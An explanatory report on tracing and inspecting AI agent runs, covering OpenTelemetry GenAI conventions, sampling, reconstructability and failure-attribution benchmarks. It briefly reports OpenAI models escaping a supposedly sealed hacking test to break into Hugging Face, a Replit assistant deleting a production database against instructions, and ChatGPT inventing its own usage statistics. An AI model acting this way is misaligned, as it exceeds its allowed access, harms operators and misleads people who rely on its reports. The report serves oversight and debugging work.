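# Inspecting the Steps Behind an AI System's Output: Traces, Reasoning Records and Their Use in Governance

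## What it means to inspect an AI system's path

When an AI system answers a question or carries out a task, it goes through steps, most of which the user never sees. It receives instructions the user did not write. It may search the web, query a database or write out its reasoning, and every word of output comes from a very large calculation. Inspecting the system's path means obtaining and reading a record of those steps to find out why an answer was wrong, whether an action broke a rule, or who should be held responsible for any damage. People who want such records often point to the web browser, where anyone can open a panel and see what a page is doing.

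### What a browser shows, and why it can

That panel is called developer tools. In Chrome, its Elements tab shows the page's current structure and styling. The Console lists errors and accepts commands in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and the Network tab lists every request the page makes, with its status and timing. *Giving AI agents eyes in the browser*, a talk by someone who led Chrome's work with developers, covers three more tabs, for stepping through code line by line, profiling speed and measuring memory. All of them show the live page, which can differ from the file its author wrote. MDN's reference page *What are browser developer tools?* explains that the browser repairs faulty markup and runs scripts that may alter the page. The user can also edit a style or run a command and watch what happens.

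None of this needs the website's permission, because whoever controls the browser can read the page's code. The code has to reach the user's machine before it can run there, and it arrives in public formats over HTTP, the public protocol that defines how browsers and servers exchange messages.

*Right Click View Source*, an essay from the makers of the web programming library htmx, celebrates the openness of the early web but acknowledges that users see only what the server sends, not the code that produced it. A customer can read every line of a bank's web page and learn nothing about how the bank decided on a loan. Seeing code also doesn't guarantee understanding it. The essay reproduces nearly all the source of Google's home page from 2000 in one screenshot. A screenshot of the 2023 version covers about a hundredth of the code, and the essay suggests that even very experienced developers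 would struggle to understand it.

### What sits on other people's servers

Nearly all of a hosted AI service runs on servers. At its centre is a language model, a program that takes in text, calculates what is likely to come next, adds a token, and repeats until the answer is complete. A token is a word or part of a word, and each has its own number. Mayo Clinic Platform's *What's Inside Generative AI's Brain* (2025) gives the example of the question "What color is the sky?", which the system first turns into a series of numeric IDs, roughly one per word.

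The model can work from only a limited number of tokens at a time, called its context window. The window has to hold the user's question, the earlier conversation, any documents, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the company behind the service places before the user's words. Most users never see the system prompt, and it can change an answer as much as the question does.

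Many systems also act as agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop, choosing actions such as searches or database changes until a task is done. The model requests an action by writing a tool call, which tells outside software what to do and supplies the arguments. The software runs, its result goes into the context window, and the model takes the next step. For example, according to Chrome for Developers' *How we introduced Gemini to Chrome DevTools*, Google's engineers gave the Gemini model in Chrome's developer tools one tool, which runs JavaScript on the page under inspection, and the loop repeats until the model arrives at a suitable reply. A run is one complete execution of such a loop, from request to final output.

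In an ordinary chat service, the user's machine sends the question and receives the reply, plus whatever else the company sends. The model runs on the servers of its provider, the company that developed it. The system prompt and the tools may be there too, or with the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, such as a shop or a hospital. The browser's Network tab still works on such a service, but it shows little.

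How much of an AI system's path an outsider can see depends on where each piece of software runs. Practical Ecommerce's *How to Extract ChatGPT's Fan-Out Queries* describes two free tools that extract the web searches ChatGPT ran to produce an answer. The tools work because that information reaches the browser, but they run only in Chrome and only cover answers that involved a web search. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, exposes far more, because the program that drives the agent's loop runs on the user's computer and only the model is remote. Willison (2025), in *claude-trace*, tried a tool by Mario Zechner that logs every request this program sends and every response it gets. He found a tool definition for launching a second agent, with a note that the user cannot see the second agent's result. Anthropic had chosen not to publish those instructions, but it could not hide them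 from someone who controlled the computer they passed through.

A circulating example seemed to show the system prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a fully hosted system from Elon Musk's company xAI. But the system might equally have run a search and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4, and Willison concluded that outsiders had no way to tell which had happened.

### The call for an equivalent

It is unclear who first made the comparison with browser tools. People who want rather different things keep making it in forum threads, blog posts and feature requests.

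Working interfaces of this kind existed before ChatGPT. *AI Chains* (2021), a research prototype, split a task into several model calls and drew them as a flow chart. Users could click on a step to see its inputs, prompt and output. They could also edit any of these, run the step again, or change how the steps were connected.

An early comparison between inspecting AI systems and inspecting web pages appears in a January 2023 Hacker News thread about the leaked system prompt of Perplexity, an AI search service. The users goodside and grahamperich were discussing whether a company could stop such leaks with a simple filter. The first, a professional prompt engineer, thought companies should be as unconcerned about leaks as web developers are about "View source" and Chrome's developer tools. This was advice about trade secrets, and nobody in the exchange was proposing an inspection tool. Another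 user, jazzyjackson, replied that an inspectable web was something to celebrate, and then guessed that in an AI future all the work would happen on the server, where nobody would expect to understand it, which remains the main objection to the comparison.

Husain (2024), in *Fuck You, Show Me The Prompt*, was annoyed at software libraries that rewrite a developer's prompts without showing the result. He used mitmproxy, a free program that logs network traffic, to read what they sent. One library's demonstration, given the goal of reading more books, made seven calls to OpenAI's model, five of them to ask for ideas. Three of the five ideas were identical ("Set aside dedicated time each day for reading"), and a fourth differed only in specifying 30 minutes. Without the log, a developer would have paid for all seven calls but seen only one fluent plan.

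Willison (2025) complained in September that companies that hide their system prompts and tool descriptions are hiding their best documentation from their most capable users. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat products in an archive going back to July 2024, and Willison says it is the only major laboratory to do so.

Some products now have a modest version of the feature. Dartmouth College's chat service has a switch named X-Ray, and Dartmouth's *How can I look at the raw messages sent to the model?* tells users to click a magnifying glass under a reply to see the raw messages that went back and forth. A developer request at the browser company Brave, Brave's *[AI Chat] "view source" mode* (2026), asks for much the same thing as a debugging aid, at low priority; it was still open that May. (Products with names like "DevTools for agents" mostly do the reverse and give an AI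 agent access to a browser so that it can test web pages, as in Chrome for Developers' *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* (2026).)

Nearly all of these show the messages going into and out of the model, which makes them a decent substitute for the Network tab. They work only if the operator cooperates or the program runs locally, and they don't show what the model did with the messages.

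### Building on logs that companies already keep

If the record sits on company servers, the companies need a reason to share it. The AI Disclosures Project has worked on that problem since 2024. Technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and economist Ilan Strauss founded the project. It is based at the Social Science Research Council in New York, according to its *Year One*.

The argument predates the project. O'Reilly (2023), in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, proposed that regulators should start with the measurements and controls AI companies already use, and require companies to disclose them regularly. His model was accounting, which began with bookkeeping that medieval merchants invented to run their own businesses, long before laws governed it. According to O'Reilly (2025), in *One Year Later*, the United States responded to the 1929 crash by requiring companies that sold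 stock to the public to report their finances truthfully and in a standard form, but left the details of the form to accountants.

A foreword to that 2025 essay says the project made little progress on a standard language for AI disclosures, but noticed that companies already had dashboards full of telemetry, the data that running software emits about itself. *OpenAI's Telemetry*, published in the project's newsletter, Asimov's Addendum, divides telemetry into logs (records of single events, such as a content filter firing), metrics (measurements such as response time or cost per request) and traces, which follow one request through all its stages. In its example, a user asks for the week's developments in quantum computing. The trace shows the system splitting the question into two web searches, removing duplicate sources, ranking the rest, and preparing an answer with citations.

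The case for using this material in oversight is that companies already collect it to run their products, so regulators could get a restricted view of it without a new reporting form. It would show which safeguards fired in practice as well as which ones a company promised, and what the company is optimising for.

The same article describes how its author asked ChatGPT for his own usage data and received confident statistics, including a count of 24 active days. He then exported his conversation history and counted 29, and most of the other figures he could check were also wrong. He had already suspected that the model had no access to its own telemetry. Anyone who wants to know what a system did has to get the record from the software that logged it rather than ask the model.

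By March 2026 the project had moved from disclosure forms towards protocols, the shared rules by which systems exchange messages. Its essay *The Missing Mechanisms of the Agentic Economy*, from O'Reilly Media, states that "Observability is the key to governance." Police watch the road for speeders and banks watch their payment networks for fraud, but the essay describes the points where someone could watch AI systems as "still emerging". It also concedes that mandatory disclosure had been politically possible for only a very short time.

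*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that requiring companies to disclose information about data does not provide a way to check that the disclosure is accurate. The same problem applies to run logs. Accounting solves it in principle by giving auditors privileged access to the books, but AI has no comparably settled profession or standard. *AI Regulation*, a law review essay from Stanford, warns that disclosure rules may demand information nobody can collect. This concern applies less to telemetry, which companies already collect. However, they collect it for their own purposes and may have no metric for a harm that costs them nothing. O'Reilly himself allowed in 2023 that some risks, including those to national security, may fall outside the controls companies already have.

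### Three records of one decision

Telemetry shows what a system did. People who ask why it did something may want either of two other records, and it is easy to give them the wrong one.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund a pair of headphones, and the shop's agent refuses.

The execution trace records the run's model calls, tool calls and hand-overs, with their order, inputs, outputs and timing. Here it would show that the agent looked up the order, got back a delivery date 41 days earlier, opened the returns policy, and sent a refusal. If the lookup had returned another customer's order, the mistake would be visible in the trace.

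The stated reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text the model writes before or between its answers and actions. It might read, "The policy allows 30 days and the order is 41 days old, so no refund is due." A person can check this justification against the policy. The model generates this text token by token, the same way it generates the refusal, and the text may not report what determined the refusal. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it does. Some providers hide this text or show only a summary.

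The internal computation is the numerical activity inside the model that produces each piece of text. Suppose the customer's spelling led the model to treat them as young or poor, and this changed the decision. The trace would contain the misspelt message but no sign that the spelling mattered, and the stated reasoning might refer only to the 30 days. Evidence of the spelling's effect would have to come from the computation or from rerunning the case with different spelling.

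The refund case is invented, but models do form such guesses about people. Berkman Klein Center's *Black Box* (2025) describes TalkTuner, a prototype dashboard that Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg's lab built on Meta's LLaMA model. It displays the model's current assumptions about the user's age, gender, race and income beside the chat, along with its confidence in them. The assumptions change as the user types, sometimes after only a greeting, and the user can adjust each one with a slider. The lab could build this because Meta makes the model available for download, which gives access that a chat window does not.

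Lawyers sometimes treat these records as one. Debevoise & Plimpton's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's briefing, argues that language models' outputs "defy step by step tracing" because they are probabilistic. It compares them to the immune system, where a person can say roughly how they caught a cold but not follow every cell. The comparison is fair for the internal computation, but the difficulty there is interpreting billions of unlabelled numbers, not chance. Because of chance, the same question may get a different answer tomorrow, but a company can still record today's run as it happens, including an agent's tool calls, which are as easy to log as any other software event.

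### Who wants to look

The shop's customer wants the reasons for the refusal in a sentence or two, and a way to dispute them. The developer who built the agent wants to find the exact tool call that went wrong. The shop, which deployed the agent, cares less about one refusal than about whether the agent applies the returns policy properly across thousands of runs. DZone's *Why Your AI Agent's Logs Aren't Earning Trust* argues that a single "show logs" button fails most of these people because it gives non-technical readers too much information and engineers too little.

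Inspection is harder for outsiders who have a duty to check. An auditor needs the record and some reason to believe that nobody has removed parts of it. A regulator wants to know whether a company met its legal obligations, but it may not know what exists to ask about when the company uses a system only internally.

The accident investigator comes last, after the harm, and may not know at first whose system was involved. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Harmonious Discourse's *The Courtesy Regime* recounts, the company described in its notice how the intruder had moved through its systems and taken internal credentials, but could not name the model behind it. Hugging Face had records of what the intruder did on its machines, but learned which models were responsible only when OpenAI came forward five days later. Two OpenAI models, one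 of them unreleased, had been running in what was supposed to be a sealed test of their hacking ability.

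## How each step of a run is recorded

Ordinary software around the model writes the execution trace as the agent runs. Web companies used the same technique to follow one customer's click through dozens of servers long before they had agents.

### Spans and how they join up

A developer starts by adding instrumentation, which is code that wraps each call worth recording. When the agent is about to call the model, the wrapper notes the time, makes the call, waits for the reply and notes the time again. Then it writes out a span, the record of that one operation. A span holds:

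- its own identifier, and that of its parent, the operation that started it
- start and end times
- a status, which shows whether the operation failed
- attributes, which are named values such as the model's name or the number of tokens it produced.

All the spans of one run also share a trace identifier. The software has to pass this identifier and that of the current span to whatever runs next. Inside a single program, the tracing library keeps both in memory. When the program calls another machine, the library adds them to the request, and the instrumentation on that machine copies them into its own spans. Engineers call this context propagation, which is unrelated to the model's context window. Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025), in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, list context propagation among the things an agent's developers must track, because an agent decides its sequence of steps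 as it runs and nobody can map it beforehand.

Programs usually send a span when its operation ends, so a parent tends to arrive after its children. The viewer collects every span with the same trace identifier, places each one under its parent and sorts siblings by start time. If one machine drops the identifiers, its spans appear as a separate trace with no link to their run.

### A common vocabulary, still in draft

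A viewer also needs to know which attribute holds the model's name. Vendors disagree even about basic words: LangSmith, a commercial tracing product, uses "run" for a single operation, while other tools use it for the whole task. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, publishes a list of agreed names that it calls semantic conventions. Its conventions for generative AI cover these main operations:

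| Operation | What the span records |
|---|---|
| `chat`, `generate_content`, `text_completion` | One call to a model |
| `retrieval` | One search of a document collection or database |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call |
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service |
| `invoke_agent` | One agent's work on a task, with the other spans beneath it |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the record of every model call to include the names of the operation and the provider. Instrumentation should add the requested model, any error and the conversation's identifier when they are available. Recommended attributes include token counts, the reason the model stopped, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The requested model and the model that generated the response have separate attributes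 because they can differ. The provider's name can be wrong because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, and instrumentation may record "openai" for another provider's model.

Recording the prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results is optional and is called content capture. OpenTelemetry recommends leaving it off by default because the text is often large and may be sensitive. A company can leave it off, put the text on the spans, or keep the text in separate storage and put only a reference on each span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data, because the company can then restrict who reads the text. But the April 2026 copy of the conventions did not define a common way to write the reference and only noted that one should be documented.

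The OpenTelemetry conventions are still a draft with the status "Development", so names can change. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.40 added the retrieval span, and version 1.41 added a count of the tokens a model spends on reasoning. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that the repository had made no official release by 21 August. A Taiwanese tutorial, *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026), still gave the status as Development on 8 October.

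Fngi warns that a dashboard that filters on one attribute name can miss data after an update without showing an error. This is quite likely because OpenTelemetry tells libraries that already emit version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep doing so unless the user opts in to the new names. A company with one old library and one new one would have some model calls under `gen_ai.system` and the rest under `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a chart built on either name would look complete while leaving out the other calls. Sentry, which sells monitoring software, recommends OpenTelemetry's conventions in *AI agent observability* but labels model calls `gen_ai.request`, which isn't one of OpenTelemetry's operation names.

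### A refund that went wrong

This example uses the online shop from the refund case again, with a different customer and invented figures. She returns an opened $80 kettle 12 days after delivery. The shop used to keep 20% of the price of opened goods, but since 1 June it has refunded them in full if returned within 14 days. The assistant refunds her $64, $16 too little, and reports no problem.

Its run produced nine spans:

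```
1  invoke_agent refund-assistant            7.4 s
2  ├── chat shop-model                      1.3 s
3  ├── execute_tool get_order               0.2 s
4  ├── chat shop-model                      1.1 s
5  ├── execute_tool search_policies         0.5 s
6  │   └── retrieval returns_policies       0.4 s
7  ├── chat shop-model                      2.0 s
8  ├── execute_tool issue_refund            0.8 s
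9  └── chat shop-model                      1.4 s
```

The model and tool calls alternate because the agent runs in a loop. The information a developer gets from each span depends on whether the shop turned on content capture.

| Span | Without content capture | Added by content capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 `invoke_agent` | Agent's name and version; no error | Customer's request and the final reply |
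| 2 `chat` | 1,150 tokens in, 40 out; stopped to call a tool | Model asks for the order |
| 3 `get_order` | No error | Kettle, $80, delivered 12 days ago |
| 4 `chat` | 1,290 tokens in, 45 out; stopped to call a tool | Model asks for the rules on opened goods |
| 5 `search_policies` | No error | Text of the policy, with the 20% deduction |
| 6 `retrieval` | Which collection the tool searched | Search words; `returns-policy-v3`, relevance 0.91 |
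| 7 `chat` | 1,980 tokens in, 60 out; stopped to call a tool | Model requests a refund of $64 |
| 8 `issue_refund` | No error | Amount of $64; payment accepted |
| 9 `chat` | 2,080 tokens in, 70 out; finished normally | Message telling the customer to expect $64 |

The run looks healthy in the middle column. Every operation succeeded, nothing was slow, and neither the amount nor the policy appears. Sentry gives a similar case, in which ordinary monitoring shows that a request succeeded in 4.2 seconds. But the third of five model calls had picked the wrong tool, which returned outdated information that the model then summarised accurately.

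With content capture on, span 6 identifies the document. A developer still has to know that version 4 replaced version 3 in June, because the conventions have no attribute for whether a policy is in force. The other search results help the developer work out what to repair. If version 4 appears among them with a lower relevance score, the search ranks documents badly. If it is missing, most likely nobody loaded it into the collection. Either way, the model applied the policy it received and did the sum correctly, so rewriting its instructions or buying a better model would probably change nothing. The developer could confirm this by replaying the case from span 6 with the current policy.

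The example works partly because the shop put a version number in the document's identifier. The conventions specify only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. If the shop had called the file `returns-policy` and overwritten it in June, span 6 would look the same before and after the change, and the developer would need to read the policy text in span 5.

### A developer-tools panel for runs

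Several products display spans in a view that a person can click through. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates this with VS Code Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and the free Aspire Dashboard. It opens with an example of an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question, which could be because of the model, a slow tool or a loop of retries. The tree of timed spans shows which one caused the delay, without any content capture.

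The product closest to a browser's panel is probably the DevTools viewer for AI SDK, a JavaScript toolkit for building AI applications. A developer registers it with one line of code, starts it with one command and opens it in a browser. According to AI SDK's *DevTools*, the viewer groups everything into runs and divides each run into steps, one for each model call. The refund case would appear as one run of four steps, with the tool calls and their results inside the steps. If an agent starts a second agent, the viewer links the second agent's calls to the original run.

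Each step shows the full input, the output, tool calls and results, token counts and timing. The viewer can also display images, audio and video that passed through the model. Content capture is therefore on by default, whereas OpenTelemetry recommends leaving it off by default. Only the raw request and response, meaning the exact data sent to and from the provider, are left out unless the developer asks for them. For streamed replies, which arrive a piece at a time, the developer can keep the raw request but not the raw response.

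It stores all this as unencrypted text in a file on the developer's own computer. AI SDK's guidance is therefore to use the viewer only for local development, never in production or with sensitive data. AI SDK also adds the file's folder to the list that the version-control program Git ignores, so that nobody publishes customers' conversations with the code. A developer at the shop could use the viewer to test the refund assistant before launch. The viewer would have no record of the kettle, because the assistant was serving real customers by then.

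### Storage and sampling

For live systems the shop needs a tracing service and somewhere to keep the results. Suppose it handles 50,000 runs a day, with 12 spans in an average run and 6 KB in an average span:

50,000 × 12 × 6 KB = 3.6 GB a day

Over 180 days that comes to about 650 GB, which would fit on a large laptop drive. Commercial tracing services charge far more than the price of a drive because they also index the data for searching, but at this size a company could reasonably keep everything.

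Long runs with full content are another matter. A model has no memory between calls, so the software normally sends the whole history again each time, and the attribute for input messages stores that history on every model call. If the first call contains *s* KB of text and each later call adds *d* KB, the inputs of *n* calls take up

*ns* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 KB.

If the first call's input is 10 KB and each later input is 2 KB longer than the one before, recording the full input of every call in a 40-call run takes 1,960 KB, although the last input alone contains all 88 KB of distinct text. At 50,000 such runs a day, the shop would store 98 GB daily, or nearly 18 TB over 180 days. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards would avoid most of this.

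Companies that don't want to keep every trace keep a sample. The method that uses the fewest resources is to decide at the start of a run whether to keep its trace, for example by keeping a random 5%, and to pass that decision along with the identifiers so that each trace is either complete or absent. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that should be available for this decision when a model call begins, none of which depends on how the run turns out: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port.

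A 5% sample of 50,000 daily runs gives the shop 2,500 traces a day, which is plenty for estimating the average cost or how often a tool fails. But if a customer complains about one run, there is a 95% chance that the shop threw its trace away. The sample can also miss rare faults. If the old policy affects 20 runs a day, the sample will contain one of them on average, but on about 36% of days (0.95 to the power of 20) it will contain none.

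The alternative is to wait until a run has finished and then decide whether to keep its record. Moshkovich and Zeltyn suggest combining random samples with rules that record more when something unusual happens. Waiting costs more because the company has to hold every span until the run ends. The rules also catch only faults that look unusual. The kettle refund had no errors and took 7.4 seconds, so a rule that keeps all errors and slow runs would discard it. Keeping every run in which money moved would save it, but somebody would have to think of that rule in advance.

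When content is stored separately from traces, a company could keep the full text of a conversation but drop the trace that showed how it fitted together. This is possible because OpenTelemetry recommends that code for uploading content run whether or not the sampler keeps the span.

### Where the record breaks

Even a company that keeps every span will have gaps, most often because nobody wrapped some of the code. Instrumentation libraries cover popular frameworks, but companies usually write their own tools, and OpenTelemetry asks developers to add spans by hand for any tool calls the libraries miss. If nobody had done this for the policy search, spans 5 and 6 would be missing, and the only sign would be an unexplained half-second between two model calls. Covering a new framework properly takes a lot of engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation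 with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

Some tools run on the provider's side. Anthropic, for instance, calls these server tools, and calls the ones that the deployer's own program executes client tools. The deployer can put a span around a client tool and record everything that happens inside it, but for a server tool it can record only what the provider sends back. Providers are starting to supply more. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public test of a feature that exports traces from its platform to the deployer's own tracing system. The provider still decides what goes into those spans.

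The steps of another company's agent are even harder to record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* separates agents that run inside the caller's program from agents on a remote service. The tree can include every model and tool call made by an agent inside the program, but a remote agent may appear as one span with nothing below it. If the refund assistant asked a courier's agent whether the kettle had come back undamaged, the shop might see only a six-second call and the answer "damaged". The shop can send its trace identifier with the question, but it will see the agent's steps only if the courier records them under that identifier and agrees to share them.

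The last gap is easy to miss because the trace looks complete. When a conversation outgrows the context window, many programs cut the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. If the instrumentation copies the conversation before this happens, the trace will contain text that the model did not receive. A developer might then blame the model for ignoring an instruction that the program had removed. The trace can also contain less than the model received, because OpenTelemetry lets instrumentation truncate long messages to save space.

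The token count, if it comes from the provider, is a rough check on whether the model received the whole recorded prompt. A prompt of 40,000 English words should come to more than 50,000 tokens. If the provider counted 8,000, most of the prompt never reached the model.

### What can an investigator reconstruct?

In July 2025 an AI coding assistant on the software platform Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. The deletion was plain to see, but it was less clear who had authorised it, which policy applied and what reasoning led to it. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) uses this incident to motivate a small pilot on whether different vendors' records are enough to answer such questions.

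He compared six formats: Amazon's Bedrock Agents, LangSmith, Anthropic's tool use, OpenAI's Agents software, OpenTelemetry traces of the kind Google's agent service exports, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI applications to tools. He ran one example record in each format through his own program, which groups the contents into decisions and checks for seven properties. The program marks each property as fully recoverable, partly recoverable, absent, or opaque, which means it exists but outsiders can't inspect it.

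| Property | Question it answers | Result in the six formats |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What did the agent have to work with? | Full in 5, partial in 1 |
| Policy basis | Which rule applied? | Full in 3, absent in 3 |
| Operator identity | On whose behalf did it act? | Full in 5, absent in 1 |
| Authorisation envelope | What was it allowed to do? | Full in 5, absent in 1 |
| Reasoning trace | How did the model arrive at the action? | Opaque in all 6 |
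| Output action | What did it do? | Full in all 6 |
| Post-condition state | What was the situation afterwards? | Full in 3, partial in 1, absent in 2 |

With partial results counted as half, Bedrock and OpenAI scored 85.7% (six of the seven properties), LangSmith and Anthropic 71.4%, and OpenTelemetry and MCP 42.9%. Solozobov also scored the Replit incident at 42.9%, based on public reports.

The percentages can't rank the vendors, as Solozobov acknowledges. He used one example per format, all six of them hand-made demonstrations with placeholder data that came with his program, and he was the only person classifying the results. The Bedrock example scored full marks for policy basis because it included a step that named "refund-policy-v3". Without that step, it would have scored "absent", as the Anthropic example did. Real systems could score higher if a company adds its own attributes,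 or lower if it removes sensitive text. The result for reasoning is partly a matter of definition, since the paper describes "opaque" as the category for model reasoning in all the formats. Solozobov plans a larger study in which two people will classify 20 to 50 real traces per format.

His general claim, that a trace may lack the evidence a particular question needs, is convincing even without the percentages. OpenTelemetry's conventions, for example, don't require a span to identify the policy or permission behind an action. In the examples that scored well on policy, the record tied a named policy to the action. The shop could do the same by adding the policy's version and effective date to every `issue_refund` span. It could then search for refunds paid under version 3 since 1 June to find other customers it might owe money, as long as it had kept their traces.

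## Finding the step where a run went wrong

In the kettle refund, the customer read the wrong amount in the message from the last span, but the out-of-date policy had entered the run three spans earlier. Agents build each step on the results of earlier ones, so a bad result can pass through many later steps that work correctly. A developer who repairs only the step where the error shows will probably see the error again.

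### Where an error shows and where it starts

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces a failure in a team of agents that had to count the films two rankings shared. At step 12, one agent fetched a table with the domestic ranking. At step 16, a second agent compared the rankings, but it left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and counted *Wonder Woman 1984*, the film just below. The error shows at step 19, which reported five shared films instead of six, but that step only passed on the count. The table from step 12 was correct, so the step to repair is 16.

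Researchers call the step where a run went wrong the decisive step, and the search for it failure attribution. Deng and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Formally, let *Y*(*t*) be 1 if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at step *t* and later steps free to change, and 0 otherwise. The decisive step is the smallest *t* for which the action was wrong and *Y*(*t*) = 1.

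A trace doesn't contain *Y*(*t*), because it records only what happened. Someone has to judge what would have happened, or rerun the agent to find out. The correction must also be one the agent could have made at the time. Writing $80 into the payment request would have fixed the kettle refund, but the model had no reason to choose that figure from the policy it had received.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the step slightly differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under Deng and colleagues' definition, the run went wrong at the first agent's step, because correcting the invention would have saved it. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, it went wrong at the checker's step, because the run could still have recovered until then.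 A developer might want to repair both agents, but a program that names the first would be marked wrong on a test that lists the second as the answer.

Some failures have no decisive step. If nobody had loaded the shop's new returns policy, the agent could have acted sensibly at every step and still paid too little.

### How well AI readers find it

Reading traces by hand is slow. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) paid software experts $12.66 per trace to mark the errors, and each trace took 30 to 40 minutes. At that rate, one person could read about 14 in a working day, and the shop produces 50,000. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to find the errors.

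Their usual test is Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs from teams of agents, some designed by hand and others assembled by an algorithm. For each run, experts marked one responsible agent and one decisive step. The original study tested three simple methods, in which a model reads the whole log at once and names the step, goes through the log step by step until it finds an error, or repeatedly chooses which half of the log contains the error.

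Deng and colleagues repeated these methods with 2026 models and compared them with their own, DeFA. With the language model GLM-5.2, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 46.7 | 68.5 |
| Step by step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 41.3 | 60.9 |
| Repeated halving | 54.9 | 31.5 | 44.6 | 60.9 |
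| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 57.1 | 71.7 |

DeFA first maps which later steps used the results of which earlier ones. It then follows each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects, and a model judges which correction would have made the run succeed. This judgement is an estimate, because DeFA doesn't rerun anything. DeFA beat all seven methods it was compared with, but it identified the wrong step in nearly half the runs.

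The large difference between "exact step" and "within one step" for the first method may be partly due to how the steps are labeled. *AgentAtlas* (2026) found a similar gap in its own tests and suggests that some models name the observation where an error surfaces, while the answer key lists the decision that caused it. A developer looking at the trace would have little trouble with an answer that is one step off, but an answer ten steps off could send them to the wrong agent.

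The logs in Who&When also leave out evidence that a developer would normally have. They contain what each agent wrote, but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this omission makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the 184 cases. They built a second dataset, TraceElephant, with complete traces of 220 failures. An AI reader that could search the trace found the exact step in 17% of cases when it saw only the agents' outputs, and in 30% when it saw everything. This is a strong argument for content capture, at least during testing. However, the reader also had the correct answer to each task, which a developer investigating a new complaint may not know. Without that answer, accuracy with full traces fell to 26%.

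TRAIL sets a harder task, in which the reader has to find all 841 marked errors in 148 traces and sort them into more than 20 types. The traces, recorded in an OpenTelemetry-based format, come from agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. The best model in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the place and the type right for 18% of errors in the research traces and 5% in the software traces. Length was part of the problem, since the software traces averaged over 600,000 tokens and were too long for three of the eight models to process.

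Even if a model scored perfectly on TRAIL, a developer would still have to work out which error made a run fail. The traces average nearly six errors each, and about 42% of all errors are slips in formatting or in following instructions, many of which did little harm.

Later results on TRAIL are mixed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the name, status and attributes of every step. GPT-4o came within two steps of the marked error in 18% of traces but never identified the exact step, and did worse than a rule that always picks the middle step. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) report that their system, Sauron, beats TRAIL's own AI judge on all three of the benchmark's quality measures.

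Published scores on TRAIL may not be comparable, because papers describe its strictest measure differently. Sanayei and colleagues count the share of marked errors that a reader finds. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as the share of a reader's reported errors that match a marked one. A reader that reports everything would score well on the first version but badly on the second.

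### Scores that may not measure diagnosis

A much larger dataset, *Who&When Pro*, has 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. The researchers know where they inserted each error, so the labels are reliable. DeFA found the exact step in 80% of a sample of 300, compared with 53% on Who&When.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give a reason to distrust scores for finding inserted errors. They trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step in isolation, so it can't compare a claim with earlier evidence, as diagnosis normally requires. It still found 100% and 95% of the faulty steps in the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agent's reasoning. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found 59% in the first system.

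The first system had another giveaway, because inserting the error also removed all reasoning from the steps after it. A program could find the error by picking the last step with any reasoning. Small language models that Xu and Gao trained on these examples scored nearly 100%, but they lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

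On a different dataset, which included both inserted failures and natural ones that agents produced on their own, another word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3% overall. The classifier found 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. A company choosing a diagnostic tool should therefore ask how the tool scores on natural failures.

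Answer keys written by people are also open to some doubt. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts hired to mark every harmful step in 289 runs disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code. The paper concludes that language models look bad at this task mainly because the tests accept only one answer.

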